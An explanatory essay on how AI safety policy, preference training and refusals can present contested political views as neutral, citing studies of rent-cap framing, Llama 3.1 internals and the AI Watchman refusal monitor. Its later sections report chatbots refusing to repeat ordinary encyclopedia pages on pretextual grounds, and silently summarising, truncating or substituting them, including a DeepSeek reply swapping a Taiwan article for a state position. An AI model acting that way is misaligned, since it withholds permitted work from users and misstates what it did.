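# Viewpoint normalisation by AI systems: how safety policy shapes what users are shown as neutral

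## How safety policy reaches the answer a user sees

Viewpoint normalisation means presenting one position on a contested question as if it were simply the answer, so that readers do not notice that anyone made a choice. Newspapers and school textbooks can do this, and so can large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A model's safety policy is the set of rules on the content and wording of its answers. Developers set these rules, and some governments add their own. Many of the rules have nothing to do with politics, such as the rule that a chatbot should not explain how to build a bomb, but the methods that enforce them also shape the chatbot's answers about abortion, immigration or rent.

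The audience for such answers is a growing minority. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did. Only 8% were using them for information about that year's midterm elections, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). But news is a narrow measure, because someone who asks a chatbot whether a rent cap would help her probably wouldn't think of it as reading the news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a survey across six countries in which 9% of people used AI for news, but 38% had used it in the past week to get information of some kind, and 57% had come across AI-generated answers in search engines.

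### What counts as normalisation

An answer normalises a viewpoint when four conditions hold:

1. The question is contested: informed people still disagree about it, over the facts or over what matters most.
2. The answer presents one position as the default.
3. Nobody tells the user that there was a choice.
4. An observer can trace the choice to a policy or a tuning decision.

Researchers have measured plenty of slant, meaning a tilt of answers towards one side whatever the cause, but tracing it to a particular decision is usually the hard part. For example, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) documents covert political bias, its term for the unequal treatment of matching topics from left and right. Its evidence shows how an answer can favour a side without doing so openly, but does not identify the decision that caused the tilt.

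*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) distinguishes censorship, where a system makes information inaccessible, from manipulation, where the user gets a distorted answer. Normalisation is closer to manipulation, but it needs no motive. It can also overlap with censorship, since withholding information about only one side can make the other side look like the default.

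Accuracy can be hard to distinguish from viewpoint normalisation, because partisans may go on contesting a question that good studies have answered. When the evidence settles a question, a chatbot that states the answer without hedging is correct, even if one party dislikes it. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on cause-and-effect findings from leading economics and finance journals. From 10,490 findings, the study selected 1,056 on which pro-government and pro-market thinking predict opposite results. The models' wrong answers leaned towards government intervention. Those answers were slanted, but they were also factual errors, so correcting them would not normalise a viewpoint.

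The line between a misconception and a legitimate view can also depend on who draws it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a survey experiment with 2,144 Americans on six economic policy topics. The researchers classed the view at odds with the consensus of "orthodox academic economists" as a misconception. They needed some such label to study persuasion, but a developer who made it a rule in a product would be deciding for every user which economists count.

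Open advocacy fails the disclosure condition. Gab, a conservative social media company, offers Arya, a chatbot its makers designed to be conservative, and people who choose it for its politics know this. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that Arya scored at the far right of a standard political quiz.

### Where policy acts

Developers build a chatbot in steps, and policy can affect each one. They first train a base model, which learns only to predict text, on a very large collection of web pages and other writing. Before training, engineers filter this collection to remove duplicates, personal data, adult sites and low-quality pages. They sometimes use crude tools, such as a count of rude words, and sometimes a classifier that scores each page.

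A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers use alignment training to turn it into an assistant. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In another version, the developer writes principles and an AI system uses them to compare the answers. In both versions, the guidance for the comparisons is a very direct form of safety policy.

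Two more controls work while the chatbot is running. A system prompt is text containing instructions on role, tone and limits, which the operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A moderation classifier is a separate model that labels the user's message, or the chatbot's draft, as allowed or not allowed. Any of these controls except data filtering can directly cause a refusal, which is an answer that declines all or part of a request. The user generally cannot tell which control caused it.

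Ball and Hackemann compare the stages and group system prompts and classifiers as control at "inference time", when the model is producing answers.

| | Filtering of training data | Alignment training | Control at inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | the pre-training pipeline | the model's weights | the running system |
| Computing cost | very high | moderate to high | negligible to moderate |
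| Expertise | high | moderate to high | low to moderate |
| Ease of change | moderate to difficult | moderate | easy |
| Depth of change | fundamental | persistent | superficial |

Two researchers based these ratings on judgement, not measurement, in a position paper, and they worry about deliberate misuse by states and companies. The comparison applies equally to policy made in good faith. A developer under pressure over a bad answer will change the system prompt because doing so costs almost nothing and takes effect at once.

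The prompt's effect is "superficial" inside the model, in that the old behaviour returns when the prompt is removed, but it can still change what users see a good deal. Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the even-handedness instructions that the company places before conversations on its website. With the instructions, the model treated matched left and right topics more alike in tone, and its score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%. It also became less helpful, falling from 64.3% to 52.4%. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, did the scoring, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the direction of the changes. Still, people using the website and programmers using the same model directly were evidently getting different political answers.

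Alignment training changes a model more deeply than a prompt does, but it leaves much of the base model in place. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) found that a partisan structure inside one Llama model survived the training, which only cut the structure's link to the output.

### Five forms

The most visible form of normalisation is uneven refusal. Phan and colleagues show GPT-5.5 responding differently to the same request for criticism of Christianity and Islam. For Christianity, it produced a long list of harms under ten headings. For Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique, with reminders that Muslims are diverse. Applying a rule against attacking religions to both would have been restrictive but even-handed. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats refusal as a negative constraint, which rules out some possible answers, and compliance as a positive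 one, which holds answers to an outside standard. The remaining forms of normalisation are less visible and come mostly through positive constraints.

An answer can omit a study, a drawback or a piece of history that would help the other side, even if every sentence in it is true.

Loaded wording takes a side in an argument through the choice of term, such as "inheritance tax" or "death tax", and "undocumented immigrant" or "illegal alien". Developers who want to avoid this need someone to write a list of which way each term leans. The labelling guide in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) marks "stricter gun control" as left, "protecting gun rights" as right and plain "abortion" as neutral. Most Americans would probably accept those labels, but the guide also marks "affirmative action" as neutral and "racial equity" as left, which is more open to argument.

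An answer can look balanced because of the two positions someone chose to place it between. The training method of Phan and colleagues makes this choice unusually explicit. For each topic, an AI model writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning sample answer. A judge model then scores new answers from 1 to 5 by where they fall between the two, and a score of 3 earns the highest reward. The researchers acknowledge that lopsided samples would give the trained model a lopsided idea of balance, so they audited their samples. Their separate test set raises a similar difficulty, since it pairs affirmative action with meritocracy, and a defender of affirmative action could fairly object that the two are not opposites. The midpoint is not neutral either. Brookings, drawing on work by Stanford researchers, notes that moderate positions are political perspectives too. Where one of the two positions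 is a fringe view, the midpoint will also be inaccurate.

The last case is a contested claim that the answer asserts without attribution. "The failed policy" presupposes that the policy failed, and "experts agree" claims a consensus without naming any experts. A claim with a named source, such as "the landlords' association says that caps reduce building", is easier for a reader to dispute because the reader knows whose view it is.

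### One question through all the stages

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her city should cap rents. The question is partly factual, since economists can study how caps affect building and upkeep, but the answer also depends on whether to give more weight to the interests of people who already have a flat or of people looking for one.

The process starts with the training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found that affordable housing was a typical topic in left-leaning documents, while markets and taxation were more prominent in right-leaning ones. A base model may therefore learn to discuss housing mainly in one side's vocabulary. A quality filter that prefers journals and official reports to online forums would then remove first-hand accounts from both tenants and small landlords. Such omissions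 are hard to repair because, as Ball and Hackemann point out, a model cannot produce information missing from its early training unless later training or the conversation supplies it.

In alignment training, raters might compare a draft that opens "Rent control reduces the supply of housing" with one that opens "Supporters and critics disagree about supply". Guidelines that reward short, confident answers favour the first, so the answer no longer says who holds the view. The same guidelines would have favoured a claim supporting rent control if the confident draft had said that it protects families from displacement. A style rule about which terms to use, such as "tenant protections" or "price controls", brings in loaded wording. If the guidelines ask for balance, the result depends on which positions are treated as the extremes. A cap tied to inflation looks like the sensible middle between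 no regulation and a freeze on every rent, but if the extremes are that cap and outright repeal, the middle position is more favourable to landlords.

The operator may then add a line to the system prompt telling the model to follow expert consensus, and that can be enough. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* used ChatGPT without retraining it, giving it the question, the respondent's answer and an instruction to argue truthfully for the consensus view.

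Finally, the tenant asks for a leaflet supporting a ballot measure on rent caps, and her neighbour asks for one opposing it. If a classifier blocks only one of the leaflets, the refusal is uneven. It is unclear how often this happens. *PoliticsBench* (2026) ran its political role-play scenarios through Llama Guard, a classifier whose unsafe categories include "elections" and "hate", and every scenario passed as safe. This suggests that at least one widely known filter allows ordinary political talk.

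### Slant without intent

None of these steps requires anyone to want a political result. Ceron and colleagues sampled six datasets behind three open model families and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all of them, by factors of roughly 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the average correlation between the positions in the data and those of the models was 0.88. Eight issues is a small sample, the correlation was not statistically significant for one of the models, and the researchers say they have not shown cause. Still, the pattern appeared in most base models, before any alignment training, and different filtering methods barely changed its direction. A slant of this kind precedes safety policy, so it would be a mistake to blame policy for it.

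The later training data complicates this. In the one model family with data available for every stage, the sets used after the base model contained less political material, but that material leaned further left. It had about 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the first set and 4.5 in the second, compared with at most 1.8 in the base model's data. Choosing those sets was a tuning decision. Ceron and colleagues did not investigate motives, and a team collecting examples of helpful dialogue could end up with this mix unintentionally.

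Sensible goals can also have political side effects. The primer *LLM Civic Discourse* cites research in which training models to be truthful gave them a left-leaning bias. A government's rules can even affect models it does not regulate. Western chatbots have censored themselves in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's influence on the Chinese text available for training.

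### Why a single answer gives so little away

A tenant who asks an AI system about rent caps might see only a courteous paragraph saying that caps help some current tenants, tend to reduce supply over time and work best alongside new building. The same wording could come from a careful reading of the research or from a rule to treat one school of economics as the consensus.

Finding a pattern requires asking the mirror-image question and comparing the answers, which hardly any user will do for a question about rent. Phan and colleagues stress that each of the 38 techniques they list is defensible on its own and that the bias shows only in aggregate. Their test used 50 pairs of topics, each with four value judgements and five phrasings, for a total of 1,000 paired queries per model.

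Users also tend to trust chatbots. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites evidence that people regard chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and so resist views they do not hold less strongly. In the survey Simon describes, 75% of those who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. Users do not often check other sources either. Across 27 markets in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source.

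## Preference training: reward models and Llama 3.1 before and after

In the rent-cap example, the raters may have only slightly preferred one draft, and another group might have preferred the other. Alignment training can amplify even a slight preference until nearly every tenant who asks gets the same framing.

### From comparisons to a reward

Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians were using decades before chatbots existed. It gives each answer a reward, r, and assumes that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

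P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. If 60% of raters prefer framing A and 40% prefer framing B, the formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. Training a reward model means adjusting it until its scores fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

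The chatbot's own training comes next. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a developer who simply maximised the reward would get a model that always gives the top-scoring answer, even where raters had split 51 to 49. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the reference model, which is the version of the chatbot they had before this step. The penalty is a number, β, times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

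new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose the reference model uses framings A and B equally often, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.405/0.1), which is about 58, so the tuned model uses A about 98% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule that, for two answers, training raises the raters' split to the power 1/β. They say β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. The table gives the share of the tuned model's answers that use framing A when the reference model uses both framings equally often.

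| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A rating guideline can therefore have a much larger effect than its author expects. If raters are evenly divided and a new guideline leads one in ten raters to switch from B to A, the split becomes 60 to 40 and B nearly disappears, although nobody has banned it. The formula favours neither left nor right, so a guideline that moved raters the other way would make B the standard answer.

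The result also depends on the reference model. If it had used A in only 10% of its answers, training on the same votes would raise that to 86.5%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", and show that the trained model can keep the reference model's imbalance even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Slocum and colleagues give the political example of an imaginary survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A chatbot that answered "minimum wage" 99% of the time would agree with the majority but misrepresent how divided the public is.

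The calculation is idealised. It allows only two answers, while a real chatbot can write endless variants, including ones that combine A and B. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. Developers often stop earlier, which weakens the effect, though Xiao and colleagues object that training still aims at a lopsided result. Some disagreement among raters is also just carelessness. In one widely used dataset, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues report that much of this is probably noise. Amplifying the majority is useful in such cases because it helps correct individual raters' mistakes.

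The standard method cannot distinguish political disagreement from random variation in raters' choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the method's assumption that each answer has one underlying reward and that people's choices vary randomly around it. The method therefore treats a 60–40 split the same way whether all the raters slightly prefer answer A or two camps hold firm, opposing preferences. Slocum's and Xiao's teams each propose changes to the training objective that would preserve minority preferences.

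The reward depends not only on the raters but also on the language model used to build the reward model. Developers usually make a reward model by retraining a language model to give scores, and some of the original model's biases remain. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every item in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave them to "Freedom". The researchers traced the pattern to the base models and found that it persisted when they trained their own reward models. One-word replies are very different from answers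 about rent, but the result means that a slanted reward could come from a base model the developer chose for its speed or price, even if the guidelines contributed nothing to the slant.

### Slant before and after tuning

Researchers had seen this sharpening in real models before Xiao and Slocum explained it. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys. They compared the probability each model gave to each option with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The base models came closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberal, well-educated people on high incomes. The most recent tuned model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option.

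On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the base model davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.772 with very conservative people. The tuned model, text-davinci-003, scored 0.721 and 0.661. It was less similar to both groups because its answers were more unanimous than those of any real group, and the drop was larger for very conservative people. Santurkar and colleagues describe its answers as close to a caricature of liberal opinion.

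The favoured groups resembled the crowd workers OpenAI had described in its research, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. These workers' views may have shaped the models' opinions, but OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models, and Santurkar and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion. AI21's tuned model kept roughly the same profile as the base models, so tuning on human feedback does not always shift opinions.

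Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political quizzes to 24 chat models, ten times each. Most quizzes placed most models left of centre, with the exception of the Nolan Test, which classified them as moderates. Five base models scored near the centre, but their scores were almost indistinguishable from random clicking. About 42% of their responses did not answer the question, and Rozado calls this part of the results inconclusive. He also retrained GPT-3.5 on left-leaning and right-leaning writing, using about seven million tokens (words or parts of words) for each, and it shifted in the intended direction both times. Tuning can therefore shift a model's political leaning easily, but the study does not establish that tuning caused the slant in the 24 chat models.

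Later work makes it harder to argue that tuning alone explains models' political lean. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado used measures other than quizzes and found a mild left lean in base models and a stronger one in chat models. Ceron and colleagues studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. They found that the base version's stances were weak but in the same direction as those of the tuned versions.

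OLMo also lets researchers find the training stage at which a habit appears. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model for a preference for harmless options, a common aim of safety policy though not a political trait. The preference was flat in the base model and after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample dialogues. It jumped after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims at the mathematical solution described above without a separate reward model. A sister model went through the same stages but never acquired the preference. Its DPO comparisons ranked the quality of reasoning, while the first model's ranked chat responses. The content of the comparisons, which is a policy choice, therefore seems to have made the difference.

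### Llama 3.1 before and after

Most of these studies looked only at outputs, but Tam, whose work on partisan structure inside a Llama model is discussed earlier, compared the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training. Meta tuned this model with supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (which keeps only the best of several sampled answers), and DPO.

Tam started with a probe, a simple statistical classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. At each layer, Llama represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the tuned model and used the probe to predict each author's party from those numbers. It worked best at layer 18 of 32. Given one random Republican tweet and one random Democratic tweet, it ranked them correctly 93.5% of the time. The probe defines a direction in the model's internal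 space, and a text's position along that direction is its partisan score, with positive scores on the Republican side.

Tam then gave both versions 84 sentence openings. Some were political ("Abortion access in America should be..."), and others covered history, science or everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, and the tuned model's from −0.011 to 0.388. The standard deviation, which is less sensitive to a single extreme prompt, also fell from 0.235 to 0.07.

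The sample answers also changed. The base model finished the abortion sentence with "a right, not a privilege", and wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". It continued the opening "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." in the foundation's voice, praising free enterprise and limited government. The tuned model called abortion a "complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments on each side, and it introduced Heritage as a conservative think tank before listing its positions. The two versions gave much the same advice on steak.

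The reward formula predicts this narrowing. If raters usually prefer a list of perspectives to a speech, training will make the list nearly universal, and it would have done the same for a partisan framing if they had preferred that.

To see what had changed inside the model, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an internal state down into a small set of active "features", here 64 from a dictionary of 32,768. She read the tweets that most strongly activated the most partisan features and identified five features with recognisable policy content, such as attacks on Biden or progressive advocacy on abortion and guns. In the base model, these features were active on some prompts, not all of them political (one was active on a prompt about a healthy breakfast). In the tuned model, all five were at zero on all 84 prompts.

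The tuned model's average score was 0.169, slightly on the Republican side, although its answers did not read as right-leaning. Tam found that 68% of this offset was a constant that came from the congressional tweets she had used to build the dictionary. Most of the rest came from a feature for formal, numbered, source-citing prose, which was more common in Republican tweets, so a partisan score can reflect style as well as politics.

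In her last experiment, Tam steered both versions on 12 prompts, which means she added a feature's direction to the model's internal state while it wrote. When she steered strongly with the anti-Biden feature, the base model wrote that federal diversity programmes were "a joke". With the same steering, the tuned model wrote that they were "designed to promote diversity, equity, and inclusion". Tam bases her claim that training cut the structure's link to the output on this contrast.

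The word "cut" overstates the evidence. Tam cites earlier work in which pushing the same tuned model along the whole partisan direction reversed its stances. In the new experiment, the strongest push on a policy feature moved the partisan score by less than 1.5 points, compared with 12 for the whole direction. The results would be the same if the tuned model only needed a harder push.

The study is also limited to one small model from 2024, and Tam notes that other training methods, or a deliberately opinionated product such as Grok, may work differently. She fitted the probe only to the tuned version, so the base model's scores show how widely its internal states vary along that direction but cannot establish how partisan those states are. That would take a probe fitted to the base model. Her claim that all 84 tuned answers were neutral relies on her own reading and a handful of published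 examples. No independent raters scored the answers.

Tam's classification of one of those examples is open to question. When she pushed the tuned model towards progressive advocacy, it wrote that diversity programmes "aim to address the historical and systemic barriers that have prevented marginalized groups" from taking part fully. She notes a subtle shift in framing but still classes the text as non-partisan. A critic of the programmes would say that the sentence assumes the barriers exist, which is a large part of what the two sides dispute.

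### Tests that leave no room to qualify

The balanced answers in Tam's study seem to conflict with the many studies that report a left lean, and she suggests that the test format explains the difference. Most of those studies used forced-choice tests, so a model that would normally set out both sides had to agree, disagree or pick an option. Its default choices may happen to be ones that the test scores as progressive. In an open-ended test, the same model can qualify its answers.

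In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) had already tested part of this idea on the Political Compass, a quiz of 62 propositions with four possible answers and no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had instructed models to pick an option. Without that instruction, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one about a quarter of the time. Of the 100 invalid responses the researchers read, 63 argued both sides.

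They also asked two models to write freely, for example in a blog post, while taking a clear stance. On roughly one in three propositions, the model mostly disagreed with a statement it had mostly agreed with in the quiz. About two-thirds of the changes that affected the economic scale went from left to right. Wording also had large effects. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than how it "perceives" a proposition, moved it further on the compass than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

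This partly supports Tam. The quiz format changes the answers, and it exaggerated the economic lean of these two models. But both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass however the researchers phrased the quiz. Rozado made a similar reply to the "spinning arrow" of the title, writing that the arrow keeps pointing in much the same direction across repeated runs, different models and different quizzes.

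Rozado's 2025 study is a more direct challenge, because three of its four measures were open-ended. Rozado had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, then counted phrases typical of each party in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. Every ordinary chat model's wording was closer to the Democrats', including that of Llama 3 8B, the immediate predecessor of the model Tam studied. The recommendations and the comments on politicians also leaned left. Another AI model labelled those two sets, so its own slant could have affected those results, but not the phrase count. When applied to a million news articles, the phrase count agreed well with independent ratings of the outlets' politics.

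Even so, Tam and Rozado may both be right about what they measured. A model finishing a sentence about abortion can survey a range of opinions, whereas a model asked for policy recommendations has to choose which proposals to make, and its choices can reveal a lean. The subject matter may also affect the result. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study set in Swiss politics, criticises earlier research for relying on abstract statements without checking whether the results predicted a model's behaviour on concrete decisions with real trade-offs. As its title indicates, it found that the lean depended on how it was measured.

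Forced-choice tests remain popular because they are easy to run at scale. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the Political Compass on the grounds that the study needed millions of responses, which would have been impractical with long answers. Such a test can show whether one version of a model differs from another, but it is poor evidence of what a tenant who asks a model about rent caps will read.

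### Honesty, harm and the left lean

Even if at least some of the lean is real, "bias" may be the wrong word for it. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that the lean is a result of good training. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, he says, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment, which are central concerns of the left. Honesty means following the best evidence, and the far right more often rejects expert findings on topics like climate change and vaccines. He concludes that a model that is both harmless and honest must lean left, and that researchers who want to remove the lean are arguing against alignment itself.

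For the honesty half of the argument, Hagendorff cites an experiment by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four collections of facts and three sizes of base model. The facts concerned science, common sense and encyclopedia entries, and they removed the few political items they found. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of fact collection and model size.

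Fulay and colleagues could not explain the pattern. They suspected that false and right-leaning statements might share a stylistic feature, such as more negation, but a simple model that used only short word sequences reproduced the pattern on just one of the four collections. Another AI model wrote the political statements, which adds uncertainty.

The topic results fit poorly with Hagendorff's explanation that accepting the scientific consensus on climate and public health puts a model on the liberal side. According to the study's regression, the truth-trained models leaned about three and a half times as far left on labour unions as on climate change. On taxes and the death penalty, they scored the right-leaning statement higher. Science does not settle whether unions are good or taxes are too high, so something other than respect for evidence was affecting the scores.

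Honesty also settles fewer questions than the argument requires. As with rent caps, two people can accept every relevant study and still vote differently because they weigh the interests at stake differently. When the facts do settle a question, they do not always favour the left. The wrong answers that Lee and colleagues found on economic cause and effect leaned towards government intervention, so a more honest model would have moved to the right on those questions.

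"Harm" raises a different problem, because people disagree about what it covers. Opponents of abortion believe it kills a human being, and its defenders believe banning it injures women, so an instruction to avoid harm gives a model no guidance until someone decides whose harm counts. Gun control divides people in a similar way, since one side is thinking of the victims of shootings and the other of people who cannot defend themselves. Hagendorff acknowledges that conservatives may put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that current alignment guidelines leave these values out. If the lean depends on which values the guidelines include, it results from how developers have chosen to define harmlessness. A different definition could produce a different lean, so the lean is not "inevitable".

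He also tries to show that left-wing values are better at preventing harm, citing research that links liberals to openness and reflective thinking, and left-led governments to lower inequality, less military spending and better public health. These are average differences between groups, much of the evidence is American, and a person's cognitive style isn't evidence of whether they are right about rent control. The conclusion also depends heavily on which outcomes he chose. Lower military spending is a benefit only if it doesn't invite an attack, and a conservative might have started the list with crime or economic growth.

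A narrower version of Hagendorff's claim holds. A test is flawed if it counts a chatbot as biased for saying that vaccines work or that the climate is warming. He is also right that no set of alignment goals is morally neutral, but this is hard to reconcile with his advice to stop treating the lean as a problem. A developer that adopts one account of harm and fairness could tell its users so, and they could judge the answers accordingly. If it describes the product only as "harmless", people who hold another account will see a contested moral position presented as ordinary good behaviour.

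## Refusals: tracking what GPT and DeepSeek models decline to repeat

Users often encounter a developer's definition of harm as a refusal. A user who gets a single refusal cannot tell whether the same chatbot would have answered a month earlier, or answered someone asking for the other side. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, a system that records refusals over time, and describe it in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*.

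### How AI Watchman works

The team wanted texts that gave a model little reason to refuse apart from their subject. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, added 20 that earlier research had found heavily censored on the Chinese web, and grouped all 421 into 52 categories such as abortion, gun policy and immigration. They collected about ten Wikipedia pages for each topic, for a total of 3,121 because some pages were used for several topics. They fixed each page at one version and machine-translated it into Chinese.

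Every two weeks, AI Watchman sends the pages, preceded by the words "repeat after me", to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot. DeepSeek receives the pages in both languages. AI Watchman counts a reply as a refusal if it contains an error code or one of a list of phrases such as "I can't repeat". It also runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier, every week.

When a model refuses to copy out an encyclopedia page, the refusal can't be blamed on a loaded question. But the request is unusual, since the median page is about 19,000 characters long and someone curious about abortion law is unlikely to ask a chatbot to recite one. A model that refuses to recite a page may still explain what is in it, so the results are better evidence of which subjects trigger a refusal than of what users fail to learn.

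### What the models refused

| System | All texts | Sensitive topics in China | Topics it refused often |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Kamala Harris |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | political animosity, religion and the death penalty |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | China's one-child policy, teenagers, criminal justice |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% | freedom of speech and liberalism in China |
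| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | persecution of intellectuals, suffering under communist rule |

DeepSeek's pattern is the easiest to explain, because Chinese law requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values". The moderation endpoint's flags were mostly for violence (81.5%) rather than politics. One flagged page, about Biden's family, described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter.

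GPT-5 refuses less often than GPT-4.1, as OpenAI has stated, but nearly all of the difference comes from fewer refusals that cite the length of the text. These made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, the two refusal rates would be roughly 1.2% and 1.1%. Length may also explain why American presidents top GPT-4.1's list, as their Wikipedia pages tend to be very long.

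### Reasons that don't hold up, and refusals that don't look like refusals

Dai and colleagues sorted the models' explanations into four categories, without treating any as the true cause: length, content policy, unverified information and legal risk. GPT-4.1 declined the page "Persecution of Uyghurs in China" as impractically long. The page was longer than about 97% of the texts, but the model had repeated something longer in more than 380 cases. GPT-5 declined "Ethnic stereotype" on content policy grounds, because the page contained derogatory stereotypes. "Tech bro", which has a section on the industry's alignment with Trump, was refused on the grounds that it contained recent claims the model could not verify, although the models repeated many other pages about recent events.

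The legal category includes the Wikipedia page "Weinstein effect", which lists people accused of sexual harassment or assault. The reply described the allegations as potentially defamatory and offered a "neutral overview" instead. A user would reasonably conclude that the page was not neutral, though the reply contained no specific criticism of it.

Other responses failed to repeat the text without openly refusing. Some gave a summary instead, cut out passages or pointed the user to other sources, while others began reciting the page and stopped partway. In the most extreme example, DeepSeek replaced a text about Taiwan with a different one that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". This is a very pure form of viewpoint normalisation, since the user gets one side's position in place of an encyclopedia article and isn't told that the text has changed.

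Dai and colleagues call all these strategies deceptive. The word fits the Taiwan answer, but it is harsh for a model that stops partway through a recital and asks whether to continue. AI Watchman doesn't count any of these strategies in its refusal rates, so a model that moved from open refusals to quiet edits would look more permissive. OpenAI has moved in roughly this direction with "safe completions", a training approach intended to replace many outright refusals with partial or more cautious answers. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) also defines censorship as refusal because of political sensitivity, and excludes "soft censorship", such as selective omission, because it does not show up as a refusal.

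### Israel in August, abortion in September

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. Each topic has about ten pages, so the model refused roughly four more pages than before. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise, and OpenAI announced no change.

In the 2 September run, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from zero to 20%, with refusals for two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The replies mentioned "potentially dangerous procedural details" and medical dosages. About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate for abortion reached 30%.

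The researchers then checked whether chance could explain the abortion results by sending some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model openly refused to repeat "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times. In the other 12 runs of "Abortion", it did not openly refuse but still failed to repeat the page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control page.

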